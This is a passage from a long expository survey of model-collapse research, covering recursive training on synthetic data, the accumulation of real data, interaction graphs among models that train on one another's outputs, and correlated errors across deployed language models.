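The model's knowledge barely changed. Its accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions fell from 57.3 to 56.7 percent in the standard version. But its confidence became less reliable, and accuracy on the fifth of questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7 to 80 percent. Given these results, some of the loss in the 2024 experiment probably came from using beam search and at least five passes over the data rather than from drift.

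### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing real data

In the main version of the 2024 experiment, each generation's output replaced all earlier data. On the web, however, old pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing the data with accumulating them. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. OpenAI models had written these stories, so the experiment's "real" data were original but not written by people. After each generation, the newest model wrote as many stories as the original collection contained.

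Loss here is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. The smallest model, with 9 million weights, started at 1.82. When new stories replaced old ones, loss rose to 2.39 in the fourth generation and 2.91 in the tenth. When new stories were added to the old ones instead, loss fell to 1.74 in the fourth generation. Accumulating stories also gives each model more data to train on. In a control where the dataset grew just as fast but consisted entirely of the latest model's stories, loss reached 2.18. Dataset size therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between replacing and accumulating, and keeping the older data accounts for the rest. Models with up to 126 million weights showed the same pattern.

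Replacement did much worse when models sampled at a lower temperature, which makes them choose likely tokens more often. At a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1, the loss reached 9.85 in the tenth generation under replacement, but was only 1.75 in the fourth generation under accumulation.

A small example explains why accumulation helps. Suppose the model is a single number, the average of its training data, and the true value is μ. The first batch of real data gives μ + e₁, where e₁ is a random error. The second batch is synthetic. It centres on the first estimate and has a new error e₂, so the average of both batches is μ + e₁ + e₂/2. The third batch centres on that and makes up a third of the data, so it adds e₃/3. After n generations the estimate is

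μ + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n

If each error has variance v, the expected squared error after n generations is v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²). The sum in parentheses never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however large n is. Under replacement, every error keeps its full weight, so the expected squared error is nv. If the dataset grows but contains only the latest model's output, the errors shrink too slowly to keep the expected squared error bounded, and it grows like the logarithm of n.

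| Generations | Replace, fixed size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The table gives squared error as a multiple of the first model's. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the bound for linear regression, in which a model predicts an outcome from d inputs. With T examples per generation and noise of variance σ², the error under accumulation is

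σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) ≤ σ²d/(T − d − 1) × π²/6

The bound holds even though the real data's share of the total, which is 1/n for the nth model, falls towards zero. It requires developers to keep the original data and train each model on all the data accumulated so far, so the hundredth model needs a hundred times as much data as the first and roughly a hundred times as much computation. Training sets have grown quickly. Meta's went from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for the third.

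If the budget stays fixed, a developer can train on only a sample of the accumulated data. *Collapse or Thrive* reports that test loss then worsens slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the loss appears to stabilise in this setting, but that nobody has a theory for it. Either way, the damage is much smaller than under replacement.

A lineage could in principle do without real data by making its synthetic samples larger each generation, but they would soon become impractically large. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example in which each estimate has a small bias and the sample size has to grow faster than the square of the generation number. The hundredth generation would need over 10,000 times as much data as the first.

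The bound also doesn't cover rare details, because it applies to average error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with a model that generates pictures of faces. Accumulation kept the main kinds of variation, but glasses and accessories became scarce, and the error rose slowly instead of levelling off.

### What counts as collapse

Much of the disagreement about these results comes from differing definitions of "collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise, or growth without limit. Four concern the range of outputs: variety shrinks to zero, whole categories vanish or blend together, rare cases disappear, or a model starts producing things that never occur in real data. The last is a change in how quickly error falls as developers add data.

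Researchers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. When Sina Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on a growing mix of real and synthetic pictures, its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who count only unlimited growth in error as collapse, cited the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids it. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues likewise hold that even a small share of synthetic data causes collapse, measured against training on real data alone.

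Even the OPT-125m experiment is ambiguous. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of rare cases. Schaeffer and colleagues report that in the graphs of the 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues, perplexity rose at first and then settled 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. They count the result as collapse in the sense of producing things that never occur in real data, because later models wrote text that the first would never have written, but not in the sense of losing rare cases or of perplexity growing without limit.

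Schaeffer and colleagues weighted each study by how realistic its assumptions are. They expect that error in future frontier models (the most capable ones) will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit. They also expect these models to lose rare cases, but do not know how many. Their weighting favours accumulation, and some of them also ran the accumulation experiments, so critics might choose other weights. But the forecast about rare cases runs against the reassuring part of their argument, and it is consistent with the mathematics of drift and the missing glasses.

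### How little real data is enough

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that, in its statistical model of language, collapse is unavoidable when a lineage trains only on synthetic data. It also estimated how much synthetic data a lineage could add to real data without collapsing. Jangjoo and colleagues later found that the requirement for avoiding collapse is very small (*Physical Review Letters*, May 2026).

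They studied exponential families, a class of fairly simple probability models that includes the Gaussian and the biased coin. In each generation, the model learns from M samples of its own output and m data points from an outside source. With m = 0 it collapses. With m = 1 it need not, even if M is enormous. In the long run, the probability of finding the model with parameters θ is proportional to

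exp(−2m × D(q‖θ))

where D(q‖θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model is from the outside source q. M does not appear in the formula. A larger M dilutes the outside point, but it also reduces the random error in each generation by the same factor, so the balance between the two stays the same. Conservation geneticists have a similar rule of thumb, that about one migrant per generation is enough to limit the loss of variety in an isolated population, whatever its size.

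Avoiding collapse in this sense doesn't make a model accurate. For a coin that lands heads with probability q, the formula implies that the model's estimate varies around q with a standard deviation of

√(q(1 − q)/(2m + 1))

With a fair coin and m = 1, the standard deviation is 0.29, and the estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 takes about 50 outside points per generation. Rarer items need more, so the amount of real data a lineage needs depends on the rarest item it has to preserve. If q = 0.001 and m = 1, the model gives the item less than a tenth of its true probability about 98 percent of the time. Even reducing the standard deviation to 0.001, which is as large as q itself, takes about 500 outside points per generation.

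Jangjoo and colleagues show that a prior, a built-in preference for some parameter values, can also prevent collapse in some models. But without outside data, the lineage's parameters then settle around the values the prior favors and retain no information about the world.

Press coverage made the result sound more practical than it is. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* described adding a single human-made data point to a model's training data, but the mathematics requires one in every generation. Yasser Roudi, a co-author of the study, told Live Science that the next step was to test larger models. The study cautions that large neural networks, which have far more adjustable weights than classical statistics assumes, operate in a very different regime.

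Experiments suggest that language models need much more real data. In *ForTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion weights through six stages. At each stage the latest model rewrote all the earlier text, and the researchers added one new portion of human text. The real share fell from 100 percent to 50, 33, 25, 20 and finally 15 percent. They then tested whether a model gave a higher probability to true continuations of its training text than to false ones, a test on which guessing would score 50 percent. On the first portion of text, which the models had rewritten at every stage, accuracy under ordinary training fell below 75 percent between the first and second rewriting. Adding human text on other subjects did not prevent this loss. A lineage reliably keeps a particular fact only if its training data still include some real data containing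 that fact.

Their remedy, truncated cross-entropy, skips tokens the model already gives a probability above 0.9, so that training concentrates on less predictable text. With it, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B took about 2.3 times as long to fall below 75 percent. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026), which reports on the version in npj Artificial Intelligence, repeats the researchers' claim that models could tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data. That figure comes from one model on one test, and the preprint's conclusion gives 1.7.

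On other tests, truncated cross-entropy did not slow the decline. When LLaMA trained on Wikipedia text, its grammar score fell from 75.1 to 63.3 percent with ordinary training and from 76.8 to 63.6 percent with truncated cross-entropy. Its common-sense score fell by about 13 points with either method. Scores with truncated cross-entropy started and finished slightly higher, which is useful but does not show resistance to collapse. Making ten passes over the data at each stage may also have caused some of the decline, given what Sumit and colleagues found about repetition. When they tried truncated cross-entropy, the entropy of the model's answers still fell, though a little more slowly.

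Real data can also have side effects. Sumit and colleagues replaced half of the model's answers with reference answers from the original datasets. The entropy of its outputs then rose from round to round instead of falling, and the model became underconfident by 19 percentage points, while its accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the model's confidence after training corrected most of the underconfidence.

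Where real data are scarce, a developer might filter the synthetic data instead. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that in their setting a model can prevent collapse by keeping only the outputs it is most confident about. In a single run with Qwen3-1.7B, Sumit and colleagues found that this kind of filtering increased overconfidence. The two results are compatible, because the proof concerns error and the experiment measured confidence, but filtering by confidence clearly has a drawback as a substitute for real data.

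These studies do not establish a single safe percentage of original data. Shumailov and colleagues saw little damage with 10 percent, while Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues saw facts disappear with 15 percent or more. Which data survived could explain the difference. In the first study, every generation drew a new random sample from the whole original dataset, while in the second, the original version of the oldest text was gone.

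### Deployed models

Nobody has shown that a deployed frontier model has degraded in this way. Live Science reported in June 2026 that collapse had not happened in any AI system in use. The most damaging experimental conditions are unusual in practice. Developers still have web crawls from before 2022. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no frontier model that started from its predecessor's weights and continued training on that predecessor's outputs, as some theoretical studies assume. Frontier models also learn from text by many other models, not just their own predecessors.

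Users would notice a large fall in general ability, so the lack of known cases is good evidence against one. It is much weaker evidence against the loss of rare facts, dialects and styles, because benchmarks mostly test common tasks and developers seldom publish enough about their training data for outsiders to trace a loss to synthetic text. A direct test would compare the probabilities that successive releases of a model assign to a fixed set of rare items from text written before 2022. Even a steady decline would leave the cause uncertain, since developers' quality filters for human text can also remove rare items.

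## Several models trained on each other's outputs

A lineage that learns only from itself is the simplest case, but a web crawl mixes text from many model families. Text from other families can restore knowledge that a lineage has lost. It can also introduce those families' errors, and a model's own errors can return to it through the others' outputs. Whether a group does better than a single lineage depends on which models train on which others' outputs and on how much real data enters the group.

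### Shared sources and a shared pool

*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) collects what developers have disclosed about their training data. Versions of GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, and GPT, Llama and PaLM also shared Wikipedia and collections of books. New versions tend to keep old sources and add to them. Phi-2, for example, was trained on the same code, forum answers and synthetic textbooks as Phi-1.5, plus a filtered part of Common Crawl. Disclosure largely stopped in 2023. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 names no sources, and Meta's report on Llama 3 mentions only a variety of them. Current models probably still share sources, but the overlap is not as well documented as it is for older models.

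Vu and colleagues used this evidence to build a model of training with K developers. Each developer starts with its own private real data and a shared set of public real data. In every later generation, all K models add text to a common pool, and each developer trains its next version on a fixed-size mix. A fraction α of the mix comes from the pool. The rest comes from the developer's original real data, and a fraction β of that real data is private.

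For linear regression, where a model is just a list of numbers, they derived how the whole group changes:

new estimates = P × (estimates from real data) + Q × (previous estimates) + noise

P and Q are tables of weights that depend on α, β and the data. At first, each developer's model gives no weight to other developers' private data. After a round of training on the pool, that weight is positive, even though nobody has shared the data. A model can therefore learn about something its own real data never covered, and under some conditions its bias there fades to zero. This also makes the models more alike. If they all come to weight the sources in the same way, they give the same answers on average.

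The estimates settle if every eigenvalue of Q has magnitude below 1, which is the discrete-time counterpart of May's condition. Under an assumption about how the generated examples compare with the real ones, this condition holds for any α below 1. At α = 1, the variance grows linearly, as it does in a single lineage without real data.

### Gains and growing likeness

The experiments used copies of three open models with 350 million to 3 billion weights. In the main experiment, one copy had science questions as its private data, another had school mathematics problems, and a collection of books served as public data. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, at β = 0.5, before and after 15 generations. Loss is again the average of −log p, so lower is better.

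| Model and test | Start | Real data only (α = 0) | Half from the pool (α = 0.5) | All from the pool (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When half the data came from the pool, each model stayed good at its own subject and became nearly as good as the other model at the other subject. Without real data, the mathematics model got much worse at mathematics. The other two models showed the same pattern. Groups of three in which the third copy had reasoning questions broadly showed it too.

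The models' answers also became more alike. Vu and colleagues measured this by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. For science prompts, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the data came from the pool and fell to 0.70 when the models used only real data. For passages from the books, it rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with the pool and to 0.59 without the pool, because both models kept training on the same books. Shared real data can therefore make models more alike on its own, so similar writing from two commercial models is not enough to show that synthetic text is the cause.

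The gain is probably larger here than it would be on the web. The prompts for the pool came from the private datasets, so the mathematics model was continuing real mathematics questions, which is a little like a company publishing its confidential exam papers with its model's answers. The models trained only on real data also got worse at the other subject, so the fall from 2.0 to 1.4 measures the pool's benefit more fairly than the gap between 2.5 and 1.4. A lower loss on worked solutions also does not show that a model solves more problems.

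Training was also light. At the settings listed for the 15-generation runs, each update used about 400 sequences from a dataset of 12,500, so the stable results on each model's own subject are weak evidence of what heavier training would do.

### Which models collapse

In the experiments by Vu and colleagues, every model learned from every other. Real connections are more selective. A student model learns from a few chosen teachers, and a hospital's model may learn only from medical records. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) allow any interaction graph and prove which models in it collapse.

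They define collapse by comparing a model with what it could have been. Let r be the model's expected error after t rounds, and r* the error it would have had if the same training method had used the same number of real examples. The model collapses if

lim sup r/r* = ∞ as t → ∞

which means that the ratio has no upper limit. A model that is always three times worse than its benchmark has not collapsed in this sense.

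Whether a model collapses depends only on its position in the graph:

1. Call every node without an incoming arrow stable. These nodes are sources of real data and models that nobody updates any more.
2. Among the models that keep learning, find those that no path of arrows from a stable node reaches. These models are cut off.
3. The cut-off models collapse, and so does every model that a path of arrows from a cut-off model reaches. No other model collapses.

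Wu and colleagues illustrate the rule with six models.

| Model | Learns from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Stable |
| 2 | Nothing | Stable |
| 3 | Models 1 and 2 | Does not collapse |
| 4 | Itself | Collapses |
| 5 | Models 2 and 4 | Collapses |
| 6 | Model 3 | Does not collapse |

Model 5 has a good source in model 2, but it collapses because it also learns from model 4, which has no path to stable data. Model 6 learns only from model 3's output and does not collapse, because all of model 3's data comes from stable sources. Ranking these two models by their proportion of synthetic data, which is the focus of the single-lineage studies, would put them in the wrong order. In another of the paper's examples, a model gets most of its data directly from nature but still collapses because of one unstable source.

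This follows from tracing a model's data backwards in a random walk. Each step goes from a model to one of its sources, chosen with probability proportional to how much data that source supplied, and adds more sampling error. If every such walk eventually reaches a stable node, the total error stays finite. In a cut-off group the walk never ends, so the error keeps growing, and any model that takes a fixed share of its data from the group takes on a share of that error.

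Wu and colleagues prove the rule for linear regression with finite samples and, in the limit of large samples, for a wide class of statistical models that includes logistic regression. The proofs assume that every arrow represents at least a fixed fraction of the learner's data. For the models that do not collapse, the linear-regression proof also assumes that all the models would be about equally good if they had real data.

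Stable models can still be inaccurate. A model that nobody updates keeps its mistakes, and its students can inherit them in every generation. The theorem guarantees only that the mistakes do not accumulate.

Adding one arrow to the graph can make every model in a group collapse. In one graph, model 1 no longer changes, each of models 2 to 5 learns from all the models before it, and model 3 also receives real data. None of them collapses. If an arrow is added from model 2 to model 1, as would happen if a developer updated an old teacher with its student's text, models 1 and 2 learn only from each other. All five models then collapse, including model 3 with its real data. In simulations, the error ratios stayed below 5 without the extra arrow, but the largest passed 80 after 50 rounds with it.

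The researchers repeated this comparison with generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Each arrow carried 5,000 images per round. On MNIST, image quality relative to the benchmark got steadily worse with the extra arrow, but without it improved at first and then levelled off. CIFAR-10 gave similar results. The theorem does not cover these networks, and each started a round from its previous weights, so the agreement is encouraging. But 50 rounds cannot show that a ratio has no upper limit, and nobody has yet run the same test with language models.

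### How large the errors get

The theorem does not say how quickly a model collapses. A small calculation, which is an illustration and not a result from either study, gives an idea. Let each model's error be the weighted average of its sources' errors plus a fresh sampling error with variance s², and let real data have no error. Two models each take a share w of their data from the other and the rest from real data. The fresh errors are independent, so the variance V of each model's error changes from one round to the next according to

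V_new = w² V_old + s²

and settles at

V = s²/(1 − w²)

If each model takes 90 percent from the other and 10 percent from real data, V settles at s²/0.19, or about 5.3 s². Without real data, V grows by s² every round and reaches 50 s² after 50 rounds.

| Share from the other model | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 s² | 1.3 s² | 1.3 s² |
| 90% | 4.6 s² | 5.3 s² | 5.3 s² |
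| 99% | 9.2 s² | 32 s² | 50 s² |
| 100% | 10 s² | 50 s² | No limit |

A pair of models with 1 percent real data does not collapse, but for the first ten rounds it does hardly better than a pair with none.

A third model, in the position of model 5, takes 10 percent of its data from the pair without real data and 90 percent from real data. Only 0.1² = 1 percent of the pair's variance reaches it, so its variance after 50 rounds is about 1.5 s². By the theorem, this model collapses and the pair with 10 percent real data does not. Yet the third model is more accurate than that pair for more than 400 rounds, which would take centuries if each round were one release of a commercial model. The graph shows which models avoid collapse in the long run, but the shares of data from each source matter more over any period that a developer plans for.

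The number of models matters as well. Suppose K models draw on a common pool to which all contribute equally, as in the work of Vu and colleagues. Their independent errors partly cancel, and the variance settles at

V = s² + w² s²/(K(1 − w²))

With w = 0.9, this is 3.1 s² for two models and 1.5 s² for eight. Without real data, the variance grows forever by s²/K per round, so a larger group slows the random part of the decline but cannot stop it.

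### Real data as self-regulation

Real data pull a group of models back towards normal, as self-regulation does for a population in ecology. If a share w of the training data is synthetic, an error common to both models in the pair shrinks each round by a fraction 1 − w, the share of real data, as in the simple model built on May's equations. Half of such an error is gone after about seven rounds with 10 percent real data, and after one round with 50 percent.

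Wu and colleagues' theorem also shows that a model need not have any real data of its own. *Reactivity of complex communities can be more important than stability* notes that some species may barely regulate themselves and that their interactions with the wider community regulate them instead. Model 6 is in this position because only the path through model 3 keeps its errors in check.

*Stabilization through self-coupling in networks of small-world and scale-free topology* finds that small increases in the self-regulation of each element can stabilise a large network. This resembles the difference between 99 and 100 percent in the table above. But *Competitive hierarchies in bryozoan assemblages mitigate network instability* examined 30 communities of bryozoans, small colonial sea animals that compete for space, and found that in every one the species' self-regulation was too weak to offset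 the feedback between them.

Feedback could similarly destabilize a group of AI models if training exaggerated what the models copied from each other. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) allows for such amplification. Each arrow from a source to a learner has a gain, the factor by which the source's errors are multiplied in the learner. Under the paper's condition, models in a single loop recover from small disturbances as long as the product of the gains around the loop is below 1. Suppose one model takes 90 percent of its data from its partner and exaggerates the partner's errors by half, for a gain of 1.35. The loop is still stable if the partner's gain is 0.5, because the product is about 0.68. A model with plenty of real data can therefore stabilize a partner that has too little. When several loops overlap, the product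 must be below 1 for every loop, but this no longer guarantees stability.

*A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) provides the best direct evidence from real data on a group of language models. Liu and Han retrained eight open models from six organisations on a shared pool of 2,100 texts for five generations, starting from the original base models in each generation. When all eight models contributed equally and the pool contained no human text, the 20 most common function words, such as "the" and "of", fell from 211 to 78 per 1,000 words. All eight models changed in the same direction. The main cause was a sampling setting that penalised repeated words. Without it, the frequency of function words rose.

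This bias is shared, so it does not cancel when many models contribute to the pool. In the calculation above, a bias b added in every round would build up to b/(1 − w), which is 10b with 10 percent real data and 2b with 50 percent. Liu and Han tested human text in pools where one model, Phi-2, wrote half or less. After five generations, the models had drifted 20 percent less than in the same arrangement without human text when a quarter of the pool was human, and 42 percent less when half was. Human text therefore reduced the drift, but by less than the 39 and 61 percent that the calculation predicts. Each measured figure comes from a single run. Restarting from base models probably also limited the drift in every version of the experiment, because those models had learned largely from real data.

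Liu and Han also tested what happens when one model dominates the pool. Vu and colleagues had set this case aside, reasoning that it reduces to a single lineage. Even when Phi-2 wrote 90 percent of the pool, the other models never moved closer to its writing than they did when all models contributed equally. At that share, Phi-2 mostly slowed the drift of the whole group, because its own writing changed little. The group did not slow down when Qwen3-1.7B wrote half the pool. The outcome may be different if models continue training from their previous weights, because the dominant model's influence could then accumulate.

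### What the theory leaves out

Wu and colleagues assume that each arrow carries a random sample of the source's output, but developers filter out most of what they collect. A filter that tests text against something outside the group, for instance by running generated code, brings in new information and may work much like a stable source. A filter that is itself a model has its own errors, and it becomes part of the loop if its developer retrains it on the group's output. Users and graders can also push the whole group in one direction by favouring particular outputs. An error that averages zero cannot represent this push.

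Developers might try to remove all synthetic text from their training data. Vu and colleagues doubt that watermarks, hidden statistical marks in a model's output, would make this possible. People can remove the marks, and companies would have to give competitors the means to detect them.

The theorem also assumes that all models try to learn the same thing. A programming assistant and a companion chatbot should differ, and text that is good for one may be bad for the other. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies models with different preferences that train on each other's curated data. Wei and colleagues allow each model its own real data and its own architecture, and they calculate how much of the variety survives. If connections run equally in both directions and every model reproduces its training mix exactly, then

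variety among outputs ≤ variety among real data/(1 + λμ)²

Variety is the variance of the models' average outputs, λ is the amount of synthetic data per unit of real data, and μ measures how well connected the graph is. When all models draw equally on one common pool, μ = 1. In that case, at most a quarter of the variety remains when half the data is synthetic (λ = 1), and at most 1 percent remains when 90 percent is synthetic (λ = 9). A group can therefore be stable and almost uniform, which is consistent with the growing similarity that Vu and colleagues measured.

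Wei and colleagues tested this with four image generators that had different subsets of CIFAR-10. Differences between the generators generally shrank faster with more synthetic data and with denser connections. Unstable training can also make models differ, so a high variety score is not always desirable. The mathematics assumes that an equilibrium exists and describes behaviour only near it.

Changes in the models are harder to include. Wu and colleagues assume that each new version has an architecture similar to the last and that training samples do not grow too quickly, but commercial training sets have grown very quickly. As in a single lineage, ever larger samples can keep a group's error bounded without real data, but the models may still collapse by Wu and colleagues' definition. For instance, if the sample size doubles every round, the benchmark error r* halves each time while the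 models' error r levels off, so the ratio r/r* grows without limit.

In practice, the hardest problem is that outsiders cannot draw the graph. *LLM Web Dynamics* (2025), which simulates a network of language models, describes the connections between real models as essentially a black box. Even without the full graph, we know that nearly every large developer has web text from before 2022. If they all keep using it, the theorem predicts that none of their models will collapse, because each has a direct path from real data. The risk of collapse is greater for small models that developers fine-tune on one another's outputs and for teacher models that learn from their own students.

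A path from real data also has to carry the right kind of data. A model may have plenty of real English news but no real text in a rare language. It is then cut off from real data for that language, even though the graph for its training data as a whole looks safe. This is consistent with the experiment by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, in which new human text on other subjects did not preserve old facts. Anyone who applies the rule therefore needs a separate graph for each kind of knowledge that matters, but the documentation developers publish is not nearly detailed enough to draw these graphs.

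## Many specialised models or a few general ones

When several models train on a common pool, their independent errors partly cancel, which favours large groups. In the calculation behind that result, every model had its own full-sized dataset. If the total amount of text is fixed, each extra model leaves less for the others, and it's no longer obvious that several specialised models are better than one general model trained on all of it.

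### One dataset, up to sixteen models

Hodel and West (December 2025, revised 2026) tested this with WikiText-2, the collection of Wikipedia articles that Shumailov and colleagues had used. They divided about 0.8 million tokens at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of OPT-125M and fine-tuned each copy on its own part. A second series used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million weights. The models then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled and divided again among the models for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, they measured perplexity on real WikiText-2 text, averaged over the models.

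The single model was best at first, as one would expect, since each model in a set of sixteen started with only about 50,000 tokens but was evaluated on the same test. The single model also deteriorated fastest, so its lead lasted only a few rounds. Sets of four did best over all ten rounds combined. The best number of models kept rising as Hodel and West counted more rounds, and it was still rising when they ran OPT-125M for twenty. Dividing the data slowed the decline, but every set still got worse over time.

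The best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to sixteen with the larger GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million weights, because a single large model deteriorated sharply in the later rounds. The best number fell with 2.1 million tokens of text instead of 0.8 million. The general pattern held with 10 percent real data mixed into the training text and with different sampling temperatures.

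*Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) studied self-training on English text and found, as the earlier experiments on single lineages had, that real data and the sampling method both made a large difference. Adding 10 percent real text to each round limited the rise in perplexity on human writing to a factor of 1.6. In another run, the model had no real text and could sample only from the most likely tokens that together made up 80 percent of the probability. Its perplexity rose from 50.3 to 2,189. The narrow sampling accounts for part of the difference between the two runs. The model in the second run also became far more certain of its predictions as they got worse, so its confidence would have been a poor warning sign.

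### Counting models with unequal shares

Hodel and West describe each set by its Hill–Shannon diversity, a measure from ecology. If species i makes up a share p_i of a community, the diversity is

D = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The result, D, is the effective number of species, meaning the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. Four species with equal shares give D = 4. If one species has 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, the sum is 0.94 and D is about 2.6. Ecologists sometimes use 1/Σp_i² instead, which gives rare species even less weight.

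| Shares of four species | Simple count | Hill–Shannon | 1/Σp_i² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10% | 4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1% | 4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

In the main experiment, all parts of the data were the same size, so D equalled the number of models. In a market where one model family answers most requests, D would be much lower than the number of families available.

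The measured diversity of model outputs depends heavily on which answers are counted. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated the effective number of comparisons in 750 answers from 15 models asked for a metaphor about time. Although 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river, the effective number was 6.2, because some models offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, the effective number was 1.9.

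Near-copies of a model inflate D, just as they inflate the number of species in May's criterion. Hodel and West avoided this by counting different training texts, so two copies trained on the same text have a diversity of 1.

### Why the larger sets lasted longer

The cancelling of random errors cannot explain this result. Suppose one model trained on all the data makes a fresh error with variance s² in each round. If K models divide the data equally, each makes a fresh error with variance Ks², because it has only 1/K of the examples. Averaging over the K models brings the pool's new error back to s², whatever K is. Without real data, the variance of each model's error after t rounds is therefore

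V = Ks² + (t − 1)s²

After ten rounds this is 10s² for one model, 13s² for four and 25s² for sixteen. The single model stays ahead indefinitely in this simple calculation, so the crossover in the experiment must come from something the calculation leaves out.

Hodel and West's main candidate explanation is that several models together can represent more than one model can. Their example is data that form two separate clusters. If half the values lie around −3 and half around +3, each half with a standard deviation of 1, a single bell curve fitted to all of them is centred on zero and puts about a quarter of its output between −1 and 1, where only 2 percent of the real values lie. Two bell curves, one for each cluster, avoid this error. This works only if each model gets its own cluster, but the experiment split its text at random. Small random parts of Wikipedia do cover different subjects,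 so some specialisation is plausible, but a split by subject would have tested this explanation more cleanly.

Since each model in a larger set also trains on less data, Hodel and West ran several controls. A single model that trained on smaller amounts of its own output deteriorated about as much as one that trained on more, so the amount of data alone does not explain the difference. Two identical models that each trained on all the data also deteriorated. Two models trained on different halves of the text did better than two trained on the same half. Each model trained on the same amount of text in both cases, but the first pair had twice as much distinct real text in total.

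The most convincing control changed which models were paired but kept the starting data and the number of models the same. OPT-125M and GPT-2 each did better when paired with the other than with another model of the same type. Because both gained, it is unlikely that the improvement came simply from one of them writing better text.

A further check points in the same direction. When the researchers trained a fresh OPT-125M on text from the set of sixteen, it did about as well as one trained on text from the single model. The larger set's text was therefore no better in general. Hodel and West suggest that text helps a model if it is closer to real data than the model itself is, which they write as

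distance(training text, real data) − distance(model, real data)

with lower values better. Text by other models can supply something that a particular model lacks, while its own text seldom can. They offer this as a heuristic, and they have not shown that it accounts for the whole effect.

A good part of the single OPT-125M's decline in self-training may be due to overfitting, in which a model learns its training text so closely that it predicts new text worse, and have little to do with synthetic text. When Hodel and West retrained the model on the same real text in every round, its test results declined about as much as in self-training. They still think self-training does damage of its own, because the model retrained on real text overfitted more yet did no worse, and because GPT-2 declined more in self-training than in retraining on real text.

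### From small models to frontier models

These experiments differ greatly from how frontier models are made. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium on 0.8 million tokens provides about one token for every 440 weights, which makes overfitting easy. Developers pretrain frontier models on many tokens per weight. Enlarging the model and enlarging the dataset moved the best number of models in opposite directions, so the results don't show what it would be if both were a million times larger. The main experiment also replaced all the real data after the first round and did not filter the output.

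These results do not justify OpenAI or Google discarding most of its training data to make its models differ more from its rivals', because a single model trained on all the data does better at first. Hodel and West point out that if the leading models already train on most of the accessible internet, splitting the data is the only way to make their data differ. If they do not, one company could add text that the others lack. In a small test of this second case, two models trained on different text did better from the start than two trained on the same part of it. Specialised models also did better from the start when the researchers tested each on its own subject matter, with one model for WikiText-2 and another for the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text.

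Diversity may also not last. The spread of perplexities across texts and models narrowed over ten rounds in all of Hodel and West's sets. Vu and colleagues also found that models grow more alike when they train on a common pool.

### How alike deployed models are

Many people deal with AI errors by asking a second model. How much this helps depends on whether the two models fail on the same questions. If each is wrong on a fraction p of questions and the correlation between their errors is φ, both are wrong on

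p² + φp(1 − p)

If two models each get 20 percent of questions wrong (p = 0.2), both are wrong on 4 percent of questions when their errors are independent, 12 percent when the correlation between their errors is φ = 0.5, and 20 percent when their errors coincide completely. Five such models would all be wrong on 0.03 percent of questions if their errors were independent, but still on 20 percent if their errors were identical, in which case the population would be a monoculture even if the models came from different companies.

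Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's with 349 models and Stanford's HELM with 71, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. The average was 60 percent on HELM, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have more options, it was 42 percent compared with 13 percent. Twenty models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions also made similar errors, with a typical correlation of about 0.65 between two models' deviations from human ratings.

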